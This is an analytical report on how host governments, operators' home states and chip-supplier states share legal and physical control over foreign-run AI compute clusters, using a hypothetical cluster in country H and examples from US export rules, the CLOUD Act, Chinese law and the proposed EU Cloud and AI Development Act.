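# Host-country control over compute clusters run by foreign companies

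## Who owns, runs, supplies and hosts a compute cluster

A compute cluster is a large group of AI chips, networked to work together on one job, in a single data centre or several linked ones. AI developers use clusters to train new models, which means using huge amounts of data to adjust billions of numerical settings called weights. They also use clusters to run finished models for users (inference) and to test research ideas before committing to a full training run. The largest clusters hold a hundred thousand chips or more, and companies often put them outside their own countries. When a foreign company runs such a cluster, both the company and the host government have some control over it. The company has the administrator passwords, while the host government has courts, inspectors and usually some control over the electricity supply. A third government may also have attached conditions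 to the chips before they arrived.

A state can locate and count computing power more easily than any other ingredient of AI. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes it as a bounded physical resource, unlike data, and estimates that the United States had around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 percent. A government elsewhere that wants a large cluster will often get it from a foreign company, most likely an American one. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compiled public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. By investment value, American companies operated 48 percent of all the projects and 56 percent of those with a reported AI use. Confirmed domestic operators accounted for 11 percent of the total value. These figures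 are rough because no operator could be identified for 36 percent of the value, so the American share could be anywhere between 48 and 84 percent. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest recent projects.

### Why companies build abroad, and why they cannot easily leave

Speed is the reason developers mention most. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that each year of delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less. They estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These approximate medians exclude the early work of finding land and the effects of the 2026 war in the Gulf.

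Only the Emirates beat the United States in that list, and their advantage in the model is just 3.5 percent, which a six-month war delay with more expensive construction and insurance would wipe out. Speed alone therefore does not explain why an American company would build abroad. Part of the reason is that the American average depends on friendly places such as Texas, and those places are filling up. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes queues for grid connections and county-level moratoriums on new data centres. It adds that sovereign funds in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia have invested in AI infrastructure, which has helped draw sites to the region.

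Customers and the law also give companies reasons to build abroad. China, Russia and Türkiye require certain categories of data to stay in the country (Heyes 2026, *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale*), so a cloud company that wants the business has to build there. In a small market, the same requirement may deter the company instead. Sources disagree more about how much distance to users matters. Brookings treats inference as sensitive to delay and therefore better placed near users, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the delay hardly matters for most AI use today but expect it to matter for self-driving cars or live translation. In their model, a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a site's value, more than twice the Emirates' whole advantage over the United States, which suggests that demand deserves more attention than it gets.

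Once built, a cluster is hard to move. Most of the computing equipment, which makes up about 80 percent of the capital cost, would fit on lorries, but the site's grid connection, cooling and permits cannot be moved. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that power, cooling, delay and reliability limit where compute in general can go. An operator that wanted to leave would need an equivalent site elsewhere, and if none were ready, it would wait two to three and a half years for one. Operators replace their chips every three to six years, so the chips could spend anywhere from a third to all of their useful life in a warehouse. During that wait, a 100-megawatt site with current chips would have earned nearly $200 million a month.

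Computing work is easier to move than the machines that run it. A customer can copy a model to a cluster in another country if that cluster has spare capacity and the model does not depend on one provider's software. A host country therefore usually has more control over the operator than over the operator's customers.

### An invented cluster in country H

In a hypothetical case, country H hosts a cluster with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. A provincial land authority leases the plot to a local property company, which owns the building and supplies power and cooling. A company from country A has installed its own chips there and runs them, an arrangement known as colocation. It uses most of the cluster and rents the equivalent of 30,000 H100s to an AI developer from country B. The supplier state is the country whose export law still applies to the chips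 after sale. Here it is the United States, whichever countries A and B are, because the chips are American designs.

Two units describe the size of this cluster. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by an H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s by this measure, so some 43,500 of them would equal the cluster in H. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and the cluster in H has a TPP of about 1.58 billion.

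That is large for one site, but it is a small share of the world's compute. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a global total above 15 million in January 2026, of which H's cluster would have been about two-thirds of one percent. The cluster's electricity use is easier for H's government to notice. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's peak demand by multiplying the rated power of the chips by 1.82, to cover the other hardware in the servers, and then by a factor for cooling and other losses in the building. If the chips were actual H100s, rated at 700 watts each, and the building losses added 20 percent, the site would draw about 150 megawatts at peak. Newer chips would need less power for the same work.

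### What each party can do alone

| Role | In country H | What it can do alone | Where it depends on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Provincial land authority | Enforce the ground lease or decline to renew it | Courts and lease terms make this slow |
| Building owner | Local property company | Switch off power and cooling, bar staff at the door | Has no access to the work on the chips |
| Chip owner | Company from A | Sell, remove or replace chips | Needs export permission and another powered site |
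| Operator | The same company from A | Log in from abroad, allocate chips, install updates, cut off a customer | Needs power, access to the building and spare parts |
| Customer | Developer from B | Choose what to train or run, load data, withdraw its model | Needs the operator to keep its machines available |
| Chip supplier | American chip company | Refuse new chips, spare parts and software support | Usually cannot stop installed chips at once |
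| Host government | Government of H | Revoke a permit, order the power cut, send inspectors, seize equipment | Needs the operator's help to see or redirect the work |

Nearly everyone in the table can stop the cluster, though at very different speeds. A power cut stops it once the batteries and backup generators run out. Refusing to send spare parts takes months to have much effect, as broken machines accumulate, and a landlord waiting for a lease to end may wait decades. These powers also vary by site. Many operators now generate electricity on site with gas turbines because the wait for a grid connection is so long. The utility has little power over an operator with its own turbines, although that operator still needs fuel and a permit to burn it.

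Far fewer parties can decide what the cluster works on. The operator can, and the customer can within limits, through the control plane, the software that allocates, updates, monitors and switches off machines. S&P Global claims that whoever controls the control plane controls the infrastructure, which is right about directing the machines but leaves out that the property company can cut their power and the government can close the site. If H's government seized the cluster, it would still have to reinstall, staff and maintain it, and a foreign supplier could refuse support. The government would do better to compel the operator to act, though its chances would depend on whether anyone inside H held the necessary passwords.

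For that reason, the administrators' location and nationality matter as much as the building's location. According to S&P Global, a host can protect itself either by having trusted local staff hold operational authority over the control plane or by acquiring the technical means to verify and constrain what the control plane does. American cloud companies already sell versions of the first approach in Europe, where they typically restrict operations to staff based in the EU. Most of these services are still within reach of US law and rely on the parent company's technology.

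The customer is listed separately because it often owns the most sensitive work in a cluster. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, mostly rented their computing power as of 2026, according to Epoch AI. In H, the government might negotiate for years with the company from A and never speak to the developer from B whose model runs on nearly a third of the chips.

Published counts of who controls the world's compute do not always separate these roles. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, proposes three tests: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. These tests improve on counting buildings, but the second can mislead in a case like the cluster in H, where the building has a local owner and the chips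 have a foreign one. The result depends on which of them counts as the owner of the data centre. Richardson and colleagues look at operators instead, but they include any company that either ran a site or provided cloud services from it. In H, that could describe both the property company, through its engineers, and the company from A.

### Whose rules apply

H's own rules apply to the cluster because it is on H's territory. Its government can tax the site, license it, inspect it and require that some data stay in the country. For example, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government can more easily regulate and bargain with a company that has sunk money into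 its territory than with one that serves it from another continent, but they concede that hosting does not automatically bring control over the models trained there.

Country A's rules still apply to the company when it operates in H. The United States and China, for instance, both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. Such claims have a different legal basis from the host's, and Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim alone does not give a country control, which depends on enforcement and on the company's cooperation.

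The supplier state's rules apply to the chips themselves, so they can bind an operator with no other tie to that state. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence for chips destined for a data centre anywhere in the world that gives more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. It also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes. The threshold is less than 1 percent of the cluster in H. If country B is China, the rental to B's developer is about forty times the threshold, and it would need an American licence even if H's government permitted it.

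This rule's legal basis is uncertain. The bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had backed a bill in Congress, apparently because it thought it needed new legal authority. The rule took effect on 19 November, so operators have to account for it for now.

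Under the same rule, whether a company needs a licence to bring advanced chips into H can depend on who buys and runs them. The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that qualifying recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, subject to reporting. If H is Malaysia and A is the United States, the company from A could bring in its chips without that licence. If the local property company bought identical chips for the same hall and ran them itself, it would have to apply for one.

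## What authority the host has and what the operator's home state keeps

A company from country A that runs a cluster in country H has to obey both governments, usually without difficulty. It pays tax in both places, follows H's building and safety rules, and keeps the records that A requires. The two governments' demands conflict when A orders something that H forbids. The outcome then depends on both countries' laws, who can access the machines, and what each government could do to the company if it refused.

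### Two legal grounds for authority over one cluster

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may claim authority, or jurisdiction. Territorial jurisdiction is authority over what happens in a state's territory. Richardson and colleagues, following a standard American reference work on foreign relations law, also include conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. Nationality jurisdiction is authority over a state's citizens and companies wherever they act. Neither ground cancels the other, so H and A both have authority over the cluster.

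A state's power to enforce rules is much narrower than its power to make them. A's parliament can pass a law that binds the company's work in H, but A's police cannot enter the data centre unless H agrees. A has to act on what it can reach at home, such as the company's executives, bank accounts and licences. H can send officers to the site the same day, but it cannot arrest a chief executive who stays in A.

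Companies often run foreign sites through a local subsidiary. If the company from A did this, the subsidiary would legally be a company of H, and A would have no direct claim on it. A could still order the parent to use its control over the subsidiary. If the parent's engineers administered the machines from A, the parent could comply without the subsidiary's help. A local subsidiary protects H much better if only its own staff hold the passwords and the parent has no other way in. The "sovereign cloud" services sold in Europe try to arrange roughly this.

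Richardson and colleagues add that existing international agreements also affect whether a legal claim turns into control. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out). Its author works for a network equipment maker and recommends a good deal of monitoring technology, but the distinction holds whether or not a state buys any. By this standard, H has a strong legal claim to the cluster but very little operational control.

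### What American and Chinese law require of operators

The CLOUD Act, an American law passed in 2018, requires providers of communications and remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Investigators still need the usual legal process, generally a judge's warrant for the contents of a customer's files. The Act does not give American officials the right to log in to a foreign data centre themselves, and it creates no duty to decrypt data.

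The test is control over the data, regardless of where the building is. A European provider with enough business in the United States can also fall under American jurisdiction, so the parent company's nationality is not strictly decisive. If A is the United States, the Act probably covers the models that B's developer stores in H, because the company from A is renting storage and processing to a customer. This reasoning does not extend to the company's own training runs, which are not a service to anyone, though an ordinary subpoena could reach the records.

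American law can also obstruct the host. The Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act amended, restricts providers from disclosing the contents of customers' communications and has no general exception for foreign governments. A government can avoid this restriction by signing an agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act, as the United Kingdom and Australia have done. Without an agreement, the operator's American lawyers might refuse to comply with a valid order from a court in H.

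China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and vaguer. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. This duty is not limited to stored data or criminal investigations, and the article does not require a court warrant. Nor does it specify how far the duty extends to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, and lawyers disagree on this. A host country can do little to settle the question, because it is unlikely to learn of a request made to the parent company in China.

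Governments that seek data held abroad often also restrict foreign access to data held at home. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The European Union's rule is milder. Under Article 48 of its data protection regulation, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement.

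In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He replied that he could not, and added that it had never happened. Microsoft could promise to store data in Europe and to contest requests it thought unfounded, but could not guarantee that those challenges would succeed. His testimony concerned ordinary public-sector data, but an AI developer renting chips in Paris from an American company would be in the same legal position.

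### When A gives an order and H forbids it

Suppose A is the United States, and a judge there issues a warrant for files that B's developer keeps on the cluster in H. H's law forbids transferring the files without H's approval. The warrant goes to the company's headquarters in A, and H may not learn of it, because a court can also forbid the company to tell its customer.

The company's lawyers first have to establish whether it controls the files. If engineers in A can open the storage system, the company has control. If only staff in H hold the passwords, it can argue that it lacks control, although the judge may ask why the parent cannot instruct its own employees.

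The company can then ask the court to cancel or narrow the warrant. If H has signed an agreement under the CLOUD Act, the company can use a set procedure for this when the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States. If H has no agreement, the company has to rely on the weaker protection of comity, an older doctrine under which a court weighs the interests of both states. The US Supreme Court held in Aérospatiale (1987) that a foreign law against disclosure does not remove an American court's power to order it.

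If the court upholds the warrant, the company has to choose which law to break. Refusing A means contempt of court and fines that can grow daily. Refusing H could mean a fine or, at worst, the loss of its permit. Losing the permit would end the site's income, so H's threat is serious if the company believes it. But H can only punish a transfer it knows about. An engineer in A can copy the files over an encrypted connection that also carries ordinary maintenance traffic, so H may not notice, and a later penalty would not undo the transfer.

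B's developer could protect itself better than H's government could. If the developer encrypted its files and kept the keys, the operator could hand over only unreadable data. This works well for stored files, but protecting a model in use is harder because the chips need the decrypted weights to run it. The developer then depends on hardware features that shield a customer's work from the operator.

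An order to cut off a customer would work differently. Suppose A sanctions B's developer and orders the company to stop serving it, but H's law forbids companies to comply. The European Union has had such a law against certain American sanctions since 1996. The company can lock the developer's account remotely from A in minutes, cutting the developer off from the equivalent of 30,000 H100s. H will certainly know what has happened, and its courts can order the company to restore the service and fine it for each day of delay.

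H's physical control of the site is of little help here. Cutting the electricity would stop the other 70 percent of the cluster too, and neither that nor seizing the machines would restore the developer's service. The government needs somebody to unlock the account, either local staff or a company that fears losing its business in H more than it fears A.

H would be in a much stronger position if A wanted the cluster to keep doing something H had banned, such as training a military model, because H could stop it with an order to cut the power. A host with physical control of the site can stop work there but can't easily make it continue.

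### How much compute the home states can reach

How much these conflicts matter depends on how often the operator comes from outside the host country. Richardson and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure this, compiling a dataset of 775 projects. They searched 193 countries and found projects in 123, with existing and planned investment of about $360 billion. The table gives their results outside the United States, rounded to the nearest percent.

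| Operator | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Chinese, outside China only | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Domestic, apart from China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects make up almost half of the total value, so a count of sites understates their position. They were the only operators with recorded investment in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight. The paper puts the share of value under foreign operators at about 53 percent. That figure appears to add the American and Chinese rows, which would wrongly count Chinese companies' projects in China as foreign. Without those projects,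 the share is about 49 percent.

Investment is an imperfect proxy for compute because construction costs vary between countries and large buyers pay less per chip. More than half the projects have no identified operator, partly because the dataset includes planned sites whose owners had not announced one. Public information on China is poor, and according to the paper, the dataset probably underestimates Chinese operators. The researchers began by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", wording that may have favoured publicised government schemes over private data centres. I trust the finding that American operators have a large lead more than any single percentage.

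The paper also estimates how much of the world's compute the American government could claim authority over. Synergy Research Group, a market research company, put 54 percent of capacity on American soil in 2025. Adding the American operators' share abroad, 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, brings the total to about 76 percent, or 80 percent with the figure for AI projects. If every unidentified operator were American, the total would be about 93 percent. The sum combines two different measures, capacity and investment. Only the 22 points outside the United States rest on the operator's nationality, and a host can object only to that part of the claim.

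An earlier study by the Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), was a census of where the largest cloud companies offer AI chips to the public. It did not consider the operators' nationality. The researchers sorted countries into those with chips suited to training, those with chips better suited to running finished models, and those with none. Their premise was that a state with AI compute on its territory is better placed to impose its rules on AI. Richardson and colleagues object that this leaves out other grounds for jurisdiction. The two studies complement each other reasonably well, since the Oxford map shows which governments have a site to inspect and the 775 projects show how often another government can give orders to the company operating the site.

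### The threat to tax data centres abroad

A home state can also use its authority over companies to discourage them from going abroad. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said at a White House press conference that American companies building data centres in other countries would face a "tremendous tax". Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, quotes him as saying first that the government would not allow such projects, then that companies could go ahead but would pay the tax. He added that he had not yet told his own officials.

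Trump gave no rate or starting date for his planned tax on US companies that build data centres abroad. His reason was that China would otherwise "take all of them", which could mean taking over the sites or gaining access to their chips. His one example was a project in Finland. *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) reports that he did not name the company, but that Google had announced in September that it would invest €13 billion there.

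Trump's threat to tax US companies that build data centres overseas has no evident legal basis. The US Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. Trump did not say whether he would ask Congress or try to use existing powers (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). A tariff would not obviously work, because a data centre in Finland is not an import. The Supreme Court also ruled earlier in the year, in Learning Resources v. Trump, that the main emergency-powers law does not authorise tariffs (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms*). Other routes remain open, but Trump has not named one.

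International law allows a state to tax its own companies' foreign business, and Congress already taxes some of it. The obstacle is political, since Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and the new Congress does not sit until January 2027. Even a narrower bill has moved slowly. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign users of cloud services, but it had not become law by 22 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

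The White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the press conference, but Stan found no policy among that day's releases, and no public step towards the tax had followed by 4 December. On 3 December Trump signed a law that encourages building in the United States without such a tax. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Signs Bill To Speed Up Permitting For Energy Projects* (2026), it shortens federal reviews of energy and infrastructure projects and requires new data centres to plan for the cost of their electricity.

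If a tax did come, its effect would depend heavily on what it covered. In H, the local property company put up the building and the company from A only installed chips in it. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* points out that Trump did not say whether leased sites would count. A tax on construction alone would push American companies towards colocation, while a tax on running chips abroad would cover nearly everything they do there and could penalise them for obeying a host's law that data must stay in the country.

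A tax might weaken the authority that Washington already has. Any project that moved to the United States would come under territorial jurisdiction, which is easier to enforce. But if the host found a French or Emirati operator instead, the American government would lose its authority over the operator and have only its export rules on the chips. Richardson and colleagues recommend the opposite policy of encouraging American companies to keep operating in strategically important places. The administration's chip rule, issued four days before the threat, also favours American operators in several countries. The remarks are therefore poor evidence of a settled policy, though companies planning a site for the next twenty years may still take them into account.

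### Whether a local site makes a country sovereign

Many governments want data centres on their soil because they expect the location to give them control. Richardson and colleagues cite India's data centre policy and the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan as examples. The figures on who operates data centres are strong evidence against this expectation. Canada has committed $2 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure, but the Just Security opinion piece *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* says that American cloud providers subject to American law still run key facilities there.

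The tax threat prompted a debate in Australia about this dependence. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, argued that American companies had good reason to keep building abroad, since putting all their infrastructure in one country would leave it vulnerable. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, replied that Australia was just as exposed if it relied on a few overseas providers. If one press conference in Washington could cast doubt on the country's plans, he said, "we don't have sovereignty. We have a lease." His members would gain from more local operators, but his description of the legal position is fair.

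A common argument is that the host keeps final physical control, and Finland offers some evidence for it. Freedom Bunker's *In Massive Blow To Google, Trump Threatens “Tremendous Tax” On Companies* (2026), a repost of another outlet's article, says that a Finnish supervisory agency ordered Google's project company to suspend work at two sites, Muhos and Kajaani. The company had cleared more than 300 hectares of forest without the required environmental assessment. Journal de l'Économie's *Finlande, un chantier de data center Google suspendu après l'abattage illégal* (2026) reports that work has stopped at all four of Google's planned sites, so it is unclear how many are affected. Finnish police are also investigating. ChannelNews' *Enquête pénale en cours contre Google en Finlande* (2026) says the inquiry is expected to continue into 2027 and that the company would face a fine if convicted.

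Trump had complained about Google's Finnish investment since September but had not stopped any of it. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo said that month that he was not very worried (Suopanki, 2026, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*). A Finnish agency then halted construction with an ordinary environmental order. Finland had a law, an agency to apply it and a site in its jurisdiction, while Trump had none of these for the tax he later threatened.

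The Finnish case is weaker evidence of a host's power over a finished cluster. Stopping work on a building site does not cut off any customers, and the forest law gave the agency no control over what Google would run on its chips. A host may also hesitate to use its power over a project it worked hard to attract. Google's investment came with an agreement to buy electricity that will help keep the Loviisa nuclear plant open, so Finland would lose more than a data centre if the company left.

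A host can get more from its territory by setting conditions before construction. An expert report published by Finland's foreign ministry recommends this, according to 聯合新聞網's *芬蘭搶AI籌碼 專家籲用地換研發投資、小國共組安全算力*, a Taiwanese news report. Lehdonvirta, who worked on the Oxford map and sat on the panel that discussed the report, said that land and grid connections are the scarce resources and that income from rent alone would soon run out. The experts want companies to compete for sites by promising research facilities and jobs in Finland. They also want other Nordic countries to set the same conditions, so that companies cannot play one host off against another.

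Some hosts choose to give up part of their territorial authority. France and the United Arab Emirates signed a framework in February 2025 for a one-gigawatt data centre in France to serve the Emirates, with "virtual data embassies" in both countries. Estonia has had a data embassy in Luxembourg for years, and Luxembourg agreed by treaty not to enter it without Estonia's permission. Under a similar arrangement, H's government would still own the road to the data centre and could cut the power, but its inspectors would need permission to enter.

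## How governments decide which foreign companies may operate

Most governments have no single permit for foreign companies that run compute clusters. Instead, different agencies carry out separate checks under laws on takeovers, telecoms or public purchasing. In the longest process, the company discloses its ultimate owners and an investment authority reviews the deal. A regulator then issues an operating licence with conditions on staff, equipment and remote access, and the government approves or refuses the site. Few governments require every step, and a company can often avoid one by changing how it enters the country.

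### From disclosure to approval

A host first has to find out who ultimately owns the applicant, which may be a local subsidiary several layers below its parent. On 29 October 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, approved new disclosure rules for companies with international telecoms licences. A draft of the rules, summarised in Legal 500's *FCC To Implement Sweeping Changes To International Section 214 Framework* (2026), requires these companies to name anyone holding 5 percent or more of their shares or votes, or 10 percent for certain listed American companies. It also requires them to identify outside contractors that can access their networks from a "foreign adversary" country, a legal category that includes China and Russia.

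The question about contractors matters because an ownership register leaves out many people with influence over a company. A lender can impose terms without owning a share, several allied investors can each stay under 5 percent, and customers are not listed either. In country H, the register would list the owners of the local property company and of the company from A, but not the developer from B.

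The next check is investment screening. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and the president can block or reverse them. A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* describes how CFIUS and its counterparts elsewhere closely scrutinise data centre deals. But a company that builds from scratch buys no business, so CFIUS generally cannot review a new site on empty land unless the land is near a military base or another sensitive place. In H, the company from A leased a hall and brought its own chips, so a similar authority might have nothing to review.

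In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a company with Chinese owners, to sell a cryptocurrency mine within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and to remove its equipment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States had authority over the purchase because of the site's location, and the same machines a hundred miles away would probably have been allowed to stay. MineOne had not notified the committee when it bought the site two years earlier, and the committee learned of it from a member of the public.

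Screening a company at entry also does not determine who will own its site later. In 2016, Chinese investors bought 49 percent of the British parent of a Sydney data centre where Australia's defence department kept files. The department then decided to move the files out.

An operating licence applies to an activity, so it can cover new sites and changes of owner, and the regulator can withdraw it. What it covers depends on how the law defines the activity. The FCC refused China Mobile a licence for international telecoms traffic in 2019 and had withdrawn China Telecom's and China Unicom's by early 2022. But none of the three needed an FCC licence to run a data centre, and in 2026 the FCC was still looking for a way to regulate their data centres.

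Governments can use licences and contracts to set conditions on how a company operates. For some sensitive public work, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which accompany a draft law, would require the provider's staff to be EU citizens and all technical support to take place inside the EU. The provider would also have to block any remote feature in foreign software that could seriously disrupt the service. Auditors would check passports, payroll records, access logs and network diagrams.

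Conditions on staff can fail when the approved person does not understand the work. Until July 2025, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Americans with security clearances entered the commands for them, so an auditor who checked only the citizenship of the people logging in would have found nothing wrong. But some of these Americans lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft ended the practice after the news organisation ProPublica reported it.

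A separate law often covers equipment. A&O Shearman reports that a European proposal of January 2026 would ban data centre operators from using components from designated high-risk suppliers in their key systems, with fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The ban would affect a European operator with Chinese equipment as much as a Chinese operator.

Companies may have some choice over who makes the final decision. Under the EU's draft law, a provider would apply to a national authority for recognition that would count throughout the EU, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that the two members of the European Parliament leading its work on the draft warned of "label shopping", in which a provider applies in the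 most lenient country. They want common standards and accredited auditors instead.

### China: a licence that foreigners usually cannot hold

China controls foreign clouds mainly through the operating licence. Renting computing power to the public counts as a telecoms service there, and with a few exceptions, foreign-owned companies cannot get the licence. Amazon and Microsoft therefore supply their technology to Chinese companies, which hold the permits, sign the contracts and run the services. Amazon's partners are Sinnet in Beijing and NWCD in Ningxia, and Microsoft's is 21Vianet. In 2017 Amazon also sold equipment for the Beijing service to Sinnet, saying that Chinese law did not allow a foreign company to own the equipment.

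In April 2024 China's industry ministry lifted the ownership limit on data centre services in pilot zones in Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. A foreign company can now own all of a data centre business there if it registers and keeps its equipment in the same zone. It still needs a licence, and the ministry approved the first 13 foreign-invested companies in early 2025. China's rules on data, security reviews and cooperation with the state still apply to operators, whoever owns them.

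A company needs this licence to sell services to others, but generally not to build a data centre purely for its own work. If H had China's rules, the company from A could use 70 percent of the cluster for itself but would need a local licence-holder to rent the rest to the developer from B. A host worried about foreign companies training powerful models therefore could not rely on this licence alone, although other Chinese laws might cover such training.

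### France and the European Union: restrictions through public purchasing

SecNumCloud is a security label that France's cybersecurity agency awards to cloud services. Its current version, from 2022, limits the shares and votes of owners based outside the EU to 24 percent for any single owner and 39 percent combined. It also requires providers to keep data in the EU and restricts access by foreign contractors. The label is voluntary, so a foreign company can run a private cluster in France without it, but French state bodies have to use protected services for especially sensitive data.

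The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission published on 3 June 2026, would extend a similar approach across the EU. Public bodies would assess the risks of their work and buy cloud services at one of four levels. The table shows the Commission's criteria and its forecast of how much state data would need each level, as reported by Digital Magazin's *Cloud*, a German technology outlet. The figure for level 4 is what remains after subtracting the other three.

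| Level | Provider under foreign control | Staff | Foreign-owned software | State data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, with one exception | No citizenship rule | Allowed | 70% |
| 2 | Allowed with safeguards | In the EU; citizens if the buyer asks | Allowed with audits and a plan for replacing it | 20% |
| 3 | Only from a country the Commission recognises | EU citizens | As at level 2 | 9% |
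| 4 | Not allowed | EU citizens | Not if foreigners control its development | About 1% |

Even at level 1, a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reports since 2021. The criteria do not name China, but they would probably exclude Chinese-controlled providers from every level. American-controlled providers could still compete for about 90 percent of state data.

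At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider has to show that its home state cannot access customers' data, interrupt the service or make it apply foreign sanctions. An American parent company cannot legally guarantee this, so the provider would have to show that its European staff could keep the parent out. William Fry's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* predicts that an American provider may have to separate its European business to a significant degree. The law's effect would depend largely on how strictly auditors judged that separation.

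In practice, an American company cannot operate at Level 3 on its own. William Fry lists conditions for recognising a foreign country, including adequate data protection, a market open to European cloud companies and a government without the power to force providers to disrupt a service. The CLOUD Act is the main obstacle for the United States. A European company could still use American software at this level if it controlled the business itself.

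None of this limits who may build a data centre. Digital Magazin notes that the draft would speed up permits without reserving the sites for European companies, and that the European Pirate Party fears this could strengthen big American companies. If H were an EU member, the company from A could build its cluster, train its own models there and rent the rest of the capacity to the developer from B without meeting any of the four levels. The rules would affect it only if it wanted government customers.

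That could change for some private customers. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) notes that the Commission could later extend the duty to assess risks. The European Parliament's draft report, presented on 11 November, goes further by requiring private companies in sectors such as energy and health to assess their critical activities, though not their whole business, according to *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* from techUK, a British technology trade body. The duty would probably still not cover an AI developer's training run unless the run supported one of those activities.

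The proposal is still some way from becoming law, because Parliament has not settled its position and the member states' governments must also agree. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) foresees a start-up period from 2028 to 2030. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European organisations supported the proposal, while its critics, mostly from outside the EU, called it discriminatory.

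Some critics think the proposed act is too weak. Irion and Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the research group Open Future, that it would probably preserve the status quo. The forecast for level 1 supports their view. If 70 percent of state data needs only a European address and a few safeguards, the largest American companies can keep most of that business.

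### The United States: case-by-case powers and a telecoms proposal

The United States has no general rule against foreign data centre operators. Since 2019, the Commerce Department has had the power, separate from investment review, to prohibit technology transactions with companies under a foreign adversary's control. This power does not depend on a takeover, so it could apply to a newly built cluster that CFIUS could not review. The department has used it against the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software and against Chinese technology in connected cars.

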